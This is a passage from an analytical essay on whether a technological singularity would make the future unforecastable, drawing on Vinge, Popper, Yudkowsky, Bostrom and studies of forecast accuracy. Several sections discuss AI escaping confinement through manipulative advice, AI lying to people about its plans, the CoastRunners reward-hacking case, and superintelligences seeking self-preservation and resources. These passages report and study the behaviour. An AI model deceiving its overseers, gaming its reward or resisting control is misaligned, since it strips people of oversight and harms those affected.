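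In Hanson's 1998 exchange, Sandberg described a difficulty that grows with the number of combinations. As knowledge accumulates, people have to specialise, so a project that draws on many fields needs many specialists. A small group would find it very hard to get far ahead of everyone else in every area, because it would lack some of the necessary knowledge. More combinations can therefore slow inventors down as well as give them more to try.

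Even if the number of items really does explode, the future may still be predictable. Thirty ingredients can form more than a billion combinations, but a restaurant's regular customers can guess most of what it will serve.

### Interactions that are weak or cancel out

Most pairs of technologies hardly affect each other. Advances in hearing aids and bridge building, for example, have little effect on each other. If each technology has strong links with only five others, ten technologies have 25 strong links and a hundred have 250. The number of strong links then grows only in proportion to the number of technologies.

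Hanson makes a related point about tools that people use to improve other tools. Tool A may help improve tool B, which helps improve tool C, which helps improve A again. Such a loop can cause a burst of joint improvement. He thinks these bursts usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history have had very large effects.

Effects can also cancel out. Suppose that each of the 4,950 pairs among a hundred technologies randomly pushes a country's demand for electricity up or down by one unit. The typical net effect is about 70 units, the square root of 4,950, compared with about 7 for ten technologies. A forecaster's uncertainty would again grow roughly in proportion to the number of technologies, not the number of pairs.

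This calculation works only if the effects are independent. Cheap computing affects thousands of pairs at once and often pushes them in the same direction, so someone who misjudges it will be wrong about all of them in the same way. Knowing that only a few interactions are strong doesn't help forecasters much if they can't tell beforehand which ones. In 1908 the connection between American family cars and Middle Eastern politics would have seemed as remote as the one between hearing aids and bridges.

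### Resistance and the surge

Evidence that change is speeding up is mixed. The World Economic Forum's writer relies on Michael Lee's estimate that the years from 2000 to 2200 will bring at least 150 inventions as important as the steam engine, about twice as many as the last five thousand years. That would be seven or eight a decade, although the writer says two. Either figure depends on which inventions count as important. Change may also speed up only for a time, as in the example of the Industrial Revolution that Jones gives on Soft Machines. In that case r would rise and then stay constant, and the prediction horizon would be shorter than it is today but would stop shrinking.

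Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, claimed in the 1998 exchange that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that resistance in the form of glitches and power failures would interrupt any group that tried to race ahead.

Not every resistive term has the effect Benford described. Take the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = 0.02x², in which x becomes infinite in year 50. If friction proportional to x removes 0.01x a year, x becomes infinite in year 69 instead. If it removes 0.03x a year, x shrinks towards zero. Obsolescence has the same all-or-nothing effect in Kauffman's equation. Growth levels off only if friction rises faster with x than the growth term. If friction removes 0.0002x³ a year, for example, x settles at 100. A shortage of skilled people might behave like that, but Benford did not show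 that it would.

Nielsen replied that a superintelligence might find ways around all the sources of resistance. He added that interruptions might be temporary, and asked what would stop the rest of humanity from following once they ended. But he took from Benford the useful idea that an individual and a large group may pass through a transition at very different speeds. A laboratory might transform its own work in a year while the country around it takes thirty, so a forecast about one is no guide to the other.

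Max More's "surge" depends on resistance of this kind. He argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experimental results, raise money, and work with slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More concluded that even if superintelligence arrived suddenly, its effects on the world would be continuous. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, he later contrasted the surge with two other senses of the singularity, including one in which AI leaves humans behind in a runaway acceleration.

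Vinge expected such resistance to weaken. In his reply to the 1998 commentators, he predicted that new infrastructure would be so much better than the old, and so easy to install, that people would have to adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old.

More's argument is a good reason to doubt that there will be a wall, but it doesn't show that people will be able to predict as far ahead as they do now. Continuous change can still be hard to predict, as it is with the weather. In the model of growing errors, a surge would raise r and shorten the horizon.

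### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a fuller case for slow change in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". *Lab vs. Life* quotes the essay's claim that the transformative effects of AI will come "on the timescale of decades". Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, explains that Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet, not as something boring or unimportant.

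In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Early adopters begin using it, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt to it. Electricity went through a similar process. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about forty years.

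Narayanan and Kapoor gave more evidence in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. American air traffic controllers still work with technology from the middle of the last century, despite the obvious drawbacks of the delay in replacing it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most such obstacles lie outside AI, so an AI that improved its own design would not remove them. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself in this way.

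These figures come from the early years of chatbots, when users had to fit an unreliable assistant into their existing work. They are weak evidence about how quickly companies would adopt a system that could do a whole job by itself.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. It treats concern about safety as the main reason Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives for expecting delay. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor also list the need to build products, change how organisations work and comply with regulations. AI could therefore spread slowly even if people soon stopped worrying about safety. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because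 people would like it to be true, but even if so, that doesn't affect whether it is right.

In their later reply, they also explain that slow diffusion is an argument about jobs and the economy, and that their views on the misuse of AI rest on other grounds. The argument is therefore of limited use to forecasters. A small group could use AI to attack a power grid without waiting for thousands of companies to reorganise, and the attack could immediately have large knock-on effects.

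Narayanan and Kapoor also do not think that slow change makes the social effects of AI predictable. They say that powerful technologies, from the car to social media, characteristically have unpredictable effects because technology and people interact in complex ways. Most observers did not foresee how many people would turn to AI companions, or the delusions that some users developed in conversation with flattering chatbots. Many had expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but this had not happened on the scale they feared. They consider it "anyone's guess" what the social effects will be in three to five years, even if AI gets no better.

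If this argument is right, planners already need some predictions further ahead than anyone can make them. For example, a health service needs ten years to train a psychiatrist, but nobody can predict how chatbots will affect mental illness over that time. It can still forecast how many old people it will have to care for, which matters more for most of its plans.

Slow institutions delay new technology, which lengthens the forecasting horizon, but they also delay the planners who must respond to it, which lengthens the lead time they need. If every change had to pass through the same institutions as the plans, it could not easily overtake them. However, some changes can bypass those institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost immediately, though most of those people may take years to make much use of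 it. Pupils may change how they do their homework within a term, while a school board takes two years to agree on a homework policy.

### Prediction per year and prediction per change

Martín Soto, who works on AI safety, has questioned whether a shorter prediction horizon, measured in years, matters at all. A block of computer chips is harder to predict than a rock, he argues, because its designers made its final state depend on a great deal of computation, whereas hardly anything about a rock's visible state does. As people turn more of the Earth's matter into computers, the Earth becomes harder to predict. Forecasters who could once predict its broad features two months ahead might later manage only a minute.

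But as much might happen in that minute as used to happen in two months. Soto suggests that planners who want to steer events should care how much change they can foresee, not how many years it takes. He asks why they should worry about the same amount of change happening faster if they were content to plan for that amount before.

The model of growing errors gives the same result. Since H = ln(E/e0)/r, the horizon multiplied by the rate is constant for a given margin. Forecasters can see 46 years ahead in the slow world and 4.6 years ahead in the fast one, but both periods contain the same amount of change because everything happens ten times as fast in the fast world.

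Soto answers that planners have reason to worry if their thinking does not speed up too. A city council that meets once a month holds about 550 meetings in 46 years, but only 55 in 4.6 years. If the same amount of change happened in the shorter period, the council would have a tenth as many chances to notice and correct mistakes. If its members could also think and meet ten times as fast, they would lose nothing. AI tools that help planners might close some of the gap.

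Faster planners could still fall behind. Soto considers people who run copies of their minds on computers and so think much faster than people do today. As others built many more thinking machines, each person's share of the world's thinking would keep shrinking unless they enlarged their own minds at the same rate.

Soto also asks whether planners could keep up if their numbers grew in proportion to events. If ten times as much were happening, ten times as many forecasters could divide the world into ten parts among themselves, but nobody would be watching the interactions between the 45 pairs of parts. Soto thinks past experience counts against this worry, but he doesn't rule it out. Planners' rules of thumb might also fail because they learned them in a slower world, and learning new ones would take time.

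His objection applies best to plans that consist mostly of thinking and talking. Other lead times depend on physical processes, such as concrete setting or children growing up, which take just as long however fast the planner thinks. The physical parts of the world will often change slowly for the same reason, so faster computers may pose little risk to a road builder's plans. The plans most at risk are slow commitments whose value depends on something that can change quickly. A student who wants to become a radiologist, for example, still faces more than ten years of training, and the software that may one day read scans in her place can change many times before she qualifies.

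## The argument that nobody can predict a more capable mind

Vinge thought the future would become opaque even if people could keep up with knock-on effects, because nobody can foresee what a mind more capable than their own will do. To foresee that, they would already need the superior ability themselves. The philosopher Karl Popper had earlier argued in a similar way that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on future discoveries, and to predict a discovery you would already need to have made it. Popper's version is easier to test, since people have been making discoveries for a long time and nobody has yet dealt with a superintelligence.

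### Popper and tomorrow's discoveries

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957; cited here in the Spanish edition, *La miseria del historicismo*, 1972), Popper criticized people who hoped to find laws of historical development and use them to predict the future, as Marxists did. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, so there can be no science of history that resembles theoretical physics.

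The argument depends mostly on the claim about the growth of knowledge. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives Popper's reason for it: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, someone who understood in 1957 what the internet would be and how it would work would already have made the discovery.

Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, gave an example in *After Virtue* (1981). One person in the Old Stone Age predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. As the first describes the rim, spokes and hub, he realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

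The example works because he describes the invention part by part. If he had predicted only that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, he could have been right without inventing anything. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the real case of people in the early twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set.

Popper found his claim convincing but did not think this reasoning proved it. His proof, which he published elsewhere, concerns a predictor, human or machine, that tries to work out its own future results. He argued that it can finish the work only after the event, when it is too late to call the answer a prediction. He extended the argument to societies of people who predict one another. The proof does not apply to an outsider who already knows the answer, such as a chemistry teacher predicting what her pupils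 will find in next week's experiment, but no outsider already knows what humanity will discover.

*Popper and the Course of History* makes a more basic objection. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then by definition nobody has it now, but the definition can't show that there will be any. A professor would be correct to tell his class that they can't know the right answers to questions they don't know the right answers to, but the exam might contain no such questions. The article still expects history to turn on discoveries that nobody foresees, because it often has before. That expectation is reasonable, but it rests on extrapolation from the past rather than on logic.

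Popper's argument therefore applies to the content of a discovery, which planners can often do without. In 1990 the Human Genome Project set out to read human DNA within fifteen years. Nobody could have written out the sequence beforehand, but biologists knew that it had about three billion letters of four kinds, and in 2003 the project announced that it had finished. People can also foresee the effects of a discovery if they know what it will do. A health official in 1950 could predict that a polio vaccine would empty the iron-lung wards without knowing whether it would contain live or killed virus. Physical limits also apply to discoveries that nobody has thought of.

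These forecasts were possible because researchers had already asked the question. Nobody was looking for X-rays when Wilhelm Röntgen found them in 1895 while experimenting with electricity in glass tubes, so a hospital planner in 1890 could not have put even a rough date on the discovery. Doctors were using X-rays on patients within months of it. Planners had more warning of penicillin, which Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 but most hospitals did not have until the 1940s. An unforeseen discovery upsets a plan only if people make it and put it to use before the plan ends. If machines shortened the delay between discovery and use, Popper's argument would matter more to planners than it does today.

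### The goldfish

Vinge often made his point by comparing people with animals. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and Orban were doing that afternoon. He expected people to be just as unable to understand a superhuman mind. He told another interviewer, Jayme Lynn Blaschke, that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity".

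Yet a goldfish can predict some of what people do. It learns to swim to the surface when its owner comes with food. Hal Finney, a programmer, made a similar case for insects in a mailing-list debate about Vinge's idea (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He asked whether insects' instincts predict people as well as they predict the rest of an insect's world. He thought it a mistake to ask whether insects understand people, since they probably don't understand anything. Butterflies' instinct to keep away from large animals suits humans too, since some humans try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have done well among humans for thousands of years. Finney concluded that people could be like ants beside a superhuman mind and still predict some of its behaviour.

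His examples are all survivors, which is a weakness. Natural selection adapted cockroaches to life with people over many generations, but it doesn't prepare an animal for anything new. Moths still circle electric lamps. The dodo evolved on an island without large predators and had no fear of the sailors who landed in 1598, and within about a century it was extinct. People would also meet the first superhuman mind with no earlier encounters to learn from, although unlike the dodo, they can think about the meeting beforehand.

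Hanson based his reply to Vinge on that difference. He denied that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence where none can understand another far above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they can't handle abstract ideas at all, whereas people can because they have a general language. People also have sciences of the mind. Even if the best new minds needed concepts that people lack, he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to people. He also pointed out that groups of people already understand things that no single member does.

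Damien Sullivan, who contributed to the same exchange, compared a superhuman mind to a newer computer with a faster processor and more memory. An old computer can carry out any calculation that a new one can, if it has enough storage and time. He thought an open-minded person could likewise understand whatever a superhuman mind did, "given time and data".

Planners may not have time to follow a more capable mind's reasoning, even if they could understand it. Suppose a machine takes a billion steps of reasoning a second and a person can check one step a second. She would need about 32 years to check one second of the machine's reasoning, so she could not use it to forecast what the machine would do that afternoon. A summary would be quicker, but then she would depend on whoever wrote it, and a machine competing with people might refuse to explain its plans or lie about them. Hanson gave good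 reasons to doubt that superhuman minds would be beyond comprehension, but those reasons give weaker support to the idea that people could predict such minds in time.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He had begun to imagine a superhuman creature whose conscious part was no deeper than a human's, but which had extraordinarily good intuition because so much was going on below consciousness. People might understand well what such a creature wanted and have no idea how it would get it, just as spectators at a chess tournament often know that a player wants to win but can't tell how the player will do it.

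### What a chess rating predicts

Yudkowsky's comparison with Deep Blue, in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds for the moves. As he explained in "Expected Creative Surprises" (2008), anyone who could foresee every move of a better player could play those moves and be just as good. But most spectators care more about who will win, and they can use the players' ratings to predict that.

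The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised gives a player's expected score as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the player's lead in rating points, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With a lead of 100 points the expected score is only 0.64, and with 800 it is 0.99.

Suppose the 0.91 comes from winning 86% of games, drawing 10% and losing 4%. If the games are independent, the stronger player will fail to win a ten-game match only about once in ten thousand matches, so a spectator can be almost certain of the result. But if he guesses each of her moves correctly 40% of the time, his chance of guessing forty in a row is about one in eight million billion, so he has practically no hope of writing down even one game in advance.

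In "Belief in Intelligence" (2008), Yudkowsky gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. He also considered a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess the next move will guess the same one whichever of the two is to play. The weak player's belief that Kasparov is better affects only the result he expects.

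Yudkowsky later called this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As an agent gets better at reaching its goals, an observer becomes less sure of its actions but more sure of their outcome. An observer of a random process doesn't gain this confidence about the outcome. Suppose a computer picks its chess moves at random, giving each move the probability that a spectator thinks a grandmaster would play it. The spectator will find the computer's moves as hard to predict as the grandmaster's, but he should expect the computer to lose.

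Vinge himself made a forecast of this kind in 1993, when he argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. He could forecast the escape without knowing what the advice would be.

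### Where chess is easier than the world

A chess spectator normally knows that both players want to win. But if a grandmaster is playing her six-year-old nephew, she may want him to win, and then her rating is of little use in predicting the result. If there is an even chance that she is trying to lose, her expected score drops from nearly 1 to about a half, the same forecast a spectator would make who had never heard of either player. Her skill doesn't improve the forecast, because it would help her lose as well as win.

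The rules of chess are fixed, so a game has only three possible results. Outside chess, a capable agent isn't confined to fixed rules and could, for instance, bribe an opponent. Yudkowsky imagined asking someone from the tenth century how people in the twentieth would cool their houses. That person might suggest building in a colder place or running a stream through the living room. They would not suggest an air conditioner, and they wouldn't see why it would work even if shown the plans, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure.

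This man could still have predicted that people who wanted cool houses would have them, but not that the chemicals in many refrigerators and air conditioners would damage the ozone layer, because he would have had to know how the machines worked. Chess moves have no effects outside the game, so spectators lose nothing by failing to foresee them. But planners have to live with the side effects of what a more capable agent does, and those can matter more to them than whether it reaches its goal.

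Finally, a chess player earns a rating by playing many opponents whose strength is already known. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. IBM then improved the machine a great deal, and by their 1997 rematch it had played too few games for anyone to say how strong it had become. A rating also covers only one activity. Nobody could have used Kasparov's to predict how he would do in Russian politics, which he later entered. Someone predicting that a superhuman mind will succeed in a new kind of contest has no earlier results from that contest to use, and may have to judge from its performance at easier tasks.

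The chess case still refutes the claim that people can predict nothing about a more capable mind. Its usefulness to planners depends mostly on what they can learn about that mind's goals.

### Forecasting from the makers' values

In 1998, Bostrom suggested that the values of a superintelligence's makers would shape the world after the singularity, which gave him a way to forecast. He assumed that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that many of the most influential people were likely to hold when the first one was built. For each value, some state of the world contains as much of it as possible. Bostrom's "track hypothesis" was that once events began to move towards one of these states, they would continue until they reached it.

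A hospital planner could make some use of it. Suppose there are five plausible values, all equally likely, and people still have bodies that fall ill under four of them. The planner can put the chance that the hospital will have patients at 80% without knowing which of the five is right. But Bostrom conceded that a forecaster who knew the right value might still know little about the world it would lead to. For example, nobody has worked out how to arrange matter so that it contains as much pleasure as possible.

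The forecaster also has to know the makers' values, which the makers may keep to themselves or disagree about. The makers may also fail to build the machine they intended. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI described a program they had trained to play the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*. They wanted the boat to finish the race, but they rewarded the program for points. The program steered the boat in circles around a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets while the boat caught fire and crashed into others, and on average it scored about 20% more than human players. A forecast based on what the researchers wanted would have been wrong. Someone who had thought carefully about the reward could have predicted a high score, but perhaps not how the program would achieve it.

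Bostrom treated unintended values as the result of an error that the makers could avoid. If such errors are common, as this one suggests they may be, the list of plausible values must include many that no human holds. The list might grow from five to thousands, and the planner would know much less about how many of those tracks have patients on them.

Knowing an agent's goals and abilities is also much less helpful for prediction when it has rivals of equal strength. The chess spectator was confident because one player was stronger than the other. If two players have the same rating, each has an expected score of a half, however good they both are. Even agents that want to cooperate can be hard to predict. Two drivers who meet on a wide, unmarked road both want to avoid a crash, but the side each chooses depends on what they expect the other to do. Bostrom suspected that a superintelligence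 might have no rivals of equal strength, and the track hypothesis is much more plausible if he was right.

### Forecasting without knowing the goal

In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom looked for predictions people could make without knowing what a superintelligence wanted. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, but that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. He called this second claim the instrumental convergence thesis. A machine that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips will each do better if it continues to exist, keeps its goal, thinks better, has better technology and controls more resources. Bostrom had already predicted in 1998, with reasonable confidence, that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction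 of the speed of light. That forecast makes sense only if nearly every goal gives an agent some use for more matter and energy.

The thesis predicts a machine's intermediate goals but not its final ones. Hospitals and casinos both raise money, so knowing only that an organisation is raising money doesn't reveal what it will build. Bostrom added that a superintelligence might pursue even these intermediate goals in ways that would not occur to people. There are also exceptions to the predicted goals. A machine with a small task that it can finish quickly has little reason to acquire vast resources, and one surrounded by stronger rivals might do better to trade with them than to seize anything.

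But sometimes planners most need to know about the means. When a government floods a valley to make a reservoir, the villagers lose their homes whether the water will drive turbines or irrigate fields. Suppose a superintelligence with any of a thousand goals would take the land and energy that people live on, and nobody could stop it. People could then predict that loss, the most important fact about their future, without knowing the machine's goal, so the future would not be opaque on that question.

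### Inside and outside an intelligence explosion

Vinge told Blaschke that the later world would be unknowable to people "on our side", which does not settle how it would look to those on the other side. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, compared the two views in "Can Intelligence Explode?" (2012). He considered a society of minds that run on computers and keep making the computers faster, while other people watch from outside at ordinary human speed.

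A simple model that Finney and colleagues debated in 1998 shows the difference. Machines that think as fast as people take two years to double their speed. Each later doubling also takes two years of the machines' own time, but for people outside it takes one year, then six months, and so on. The doublings add up to four years of outside time, at which point the speed becomes infinite. After ten doublings, the machines have lived through twenty years, and people outside have about a day and a half left before that point. Yudkowsky, who wrote the model, said he meant it as an illustration of feedback, not a realistic scenario.

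Hutter argued that the insiders would not notice any explosion of speed if everything around them accelerated equally. A two-year project would still seem to take them two years, but the outside world would appear to slow to a halt. Outsiders would find the society harder and harder to follow. Its messages might eventually look like random noise, because efficient compression removes recognisable patterns. Outsiders could still measure some totals, such as how much electricity the computers were using.

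In the interview that Orban published, Vinge recalled hearing a similar objection from the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything Vinge said except the word "singularity", because he thought the transition would be smooth and intelligible to anyone who took part. "I intend to ride that curve," he told Vinge. By 2008 Vinge accepted that his claim might be irrelevant if people became more intelligent along the way.

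In 1998, however, Vinge had doubted that someone who went through such a change would still be the same person. He compared it to an embryo growing into a child, a difference he thought too great to call mere enhancement. If he was right, an ordinary person who joins the new world in order to understand it may no longer be the same person by the time they do.

The insiders could not foresee everything either. Popper meant his proof to cover machines and societies of predictors, so if it is sound, a society of superhuman minds could not predict its own discoveries any more than people can predict theirs. Each member would also have rivals that thought as fast as it did. The insiders might be able to plan their next two years about as well as people can today. After ten doublings, those two years would last less than a day for anyone who stayed outside, so outsiders would not have the same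 time to think.

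## How far ahead forecasts of technology have worked

If knock-on effects or superior minds are making the future opaque, forecasts should start to fail at shorter lead times than they used to. People can check this by comparing old forecasts with what happened, but few have done so carefully. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a search that found only a few systematic studies of forecasts looking at least ten years ahead. These studies shared many of the same limitations.

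### The cost of a technology

The largest body of evidence concerns costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly figures for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They tested how well people could have predicted each cost by assuming it would keep changing at its recent rate. For every possible starting year, they calculated the average rate over the previous five years and projected it up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 of the technologies, which they compared with the actual costs.

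Such forecasts go wrong for two reasons. Every year brings a shock, such as a shortage of a raw material, and the shocks add up. The forecaster also has only a few years of data and so misjudges the underlying trend. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past yearly changes and τ the lead time in years, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

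The first term comes from the shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. The second term is larger once the lead time exceeds m. Real errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of unusually fast change tend to cluster. At lead times beyond eleven years, costs also tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast.

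The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, with yearly shocks of about 15%. For a forecaster with five years of data, the simple formula gives these typical errors:

| Lead time | Trend forecast is wrong by a factor of | "No change" is wrong by a factor of | Skill of the trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.18 | 1.20 | 17% |
| 10 years | 2.3 | 3.0 | 45% |
| 20 years | 4.5 | 8.2 | 49% |

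The trend forecast's error grows much larger with lead time, but its skill rises because the error of the "no change" forecast grows even faster. On these figures, the prediction horizon for solar panels is longer than twenty years. A planner may still have no use for a forecast that is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. With 33 years of past costs, the typical error at twenty years falls to a factor of 2.3. Using that longer record, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

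The sample favours trends, however, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them nuclear power, crude oil and American corn. They chose these using the whole record, which nobody would have had at the time. For a technology with no underlying trend, projecting the last five years forward is worse than predicting no change at every lead time. Farmer and Lafond found that their basic results depended little on which data they included, but those results concern how fast errors grow, not how often a trend beats a prediction of no change. Experts do not necessarily forecast better than trends do. For several decades, their forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

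Another common method uses Wright's law, which says that a cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with extrapolating cost over time. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement gives a forecaster little extra reason for confidence.

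### Forecasts scored as right or wrong

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a study of forecasts on many subjects, though it found the results difficult to learn from. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including United Nations population projections, NASA studies and *The Limits to Growth*. Mullins's team managed to check 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years.

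Mullins compared the success rates with the 21% she estimated for a random guess. She found no significant difference between lead times and concluded that none was more accurate than another. But a wider margin is easier to hit by luck, so the last column below applies her assumptions to each lead time separately.

| Lead time | Forecasts checked | Success rate | Random guess with the same margin |
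|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | about 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | about 17% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% | about 31% |

The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guesses, while those for more than twenty years ahead did only slightly better. This suggests that skill declined with lead time and had nearly disappeared after a few decades. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the longest lead times were spread evenly between 21 and 36 years, and because a guess about dates is a strange baseline for a forecast of something like a city's population in 2000. With only 47 ten-year forecasts, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 48%.

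The study's claim that every forecasting method beats a random guess is even weaker. Mullins began by assuming that each method was at least as good as guessing and found no strong evidence against this, which doesn't show that any method is better than guessing. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time, compared with 49% for forecasts that extended numerical trends, a difference too large to put down to chance.

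Vague wording makes all these figures less certain. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, predicted in 1964 that by 1984 soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". Soldiers had been using the bazooka since 1942, so Mullins's team supposed it had misunderstood the prediction. Under Mullins's rules, "flying cars will exist by 2010" is correct, because somebody had built one by then, but "flying cars will be commonplace by 2010" is wrong. Someone who wrote the first sentence may well have been picturing flying cars in common use. About 41% of the forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation of this kind. A scorer who wants to be fair to a vague forecast can usually find something that matches it, which makes forecasters look better than they were.

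Forecasts about technology succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 18% for forecasts about the economy. Accuracy also varied widely within technology. In 1967 the futurologists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical predictions in *The Year 2000*. Albright (2002) reported that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, but fewer than half in every other field. He attributed the difference to steady trends in computing that were already visible in 1967. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though the data did not explain why. Expert judgment was best for predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best for predicting when.

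*The Year 2000* did worse in Mullins's study, where 12 of the 32 forecasts she checked succeeded. The two scores are hard to compare because she checked a different set of forecasts from Albright and required them to be right about the date. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports that experts gave 1990s forecasts about weapons and equipment in 2020 an average accuracy of 0.76. That is much higher than the success rate in Mullins's study, but without a baseline nobody can tell how much of it was skill. Armies keep equipment for decades, so someone who predicted that most of it would stay the same might have scored well too.

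### Two verdicts on the futurists

The lack of a baseline also helps explain why two careful readers reached opposite conclusions about the records of famous futurists. In *the track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky considered predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein that looked at least thirty years ahead, and often more than fifty. Asimov got about half of his right, including some that were far from obvious. Clarke had a similar success rate with less impressive predictions, and Heinlein's rate was closer to 35%. Karnofsky thought this was a respectable result, and added that comparing it with today's forecasts about AI was in many ways unfair because the novelists had put much less work into theirs.

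In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu judged that futurists had a bad record. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the names himself. According to *dan luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he also took the result as evidence against current attempts to plan for the very long term by making such predictions. A reply, *dan luu on futurist predictions*, objects mainly to his treatment of Karnofsky's analysis, and its author would have judged the forecasters' records quite differently.

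Luu and Karnofsky judged different people's predictions by different standards. A success rate means little unless we know how likely each prediction was to come true. Getting half right is impressive if the predictions were unlikely, but poor if they were nearly certain. Nobody recorded how likely Asimov's predictions seemed to well-informed people when he made them, and anyone who tries to estimate that now already knows which ones came true.

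Fame distorts these records too. Suppose a thousand people each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin. About eleven of them will get at least nine right, and if publishers reprint only those eleven, readers will think some people can predict the future. Luu avoided picking favourites by using a Wikipedia list, but the people on it may have become well known partly because some of their predictions came true. Selection can also make forecasters look worse, because people enjoy repeating spectacular mistakes. A fair sample would have to include forgotten forecasts.

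### Politics twenty-five years ahead

Forecasts of world politics provide the best long-range record for measuring skill, because the forecasters gave probabilities for questions written in advance. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored answers that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. All estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change through secession, war or negotiation.

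The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The "actual frequency" baseline assigns every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. This baseline has an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known that share beforehand.

| Question | Lead time | Experts | Other forecasters | Actual frequency | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
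| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

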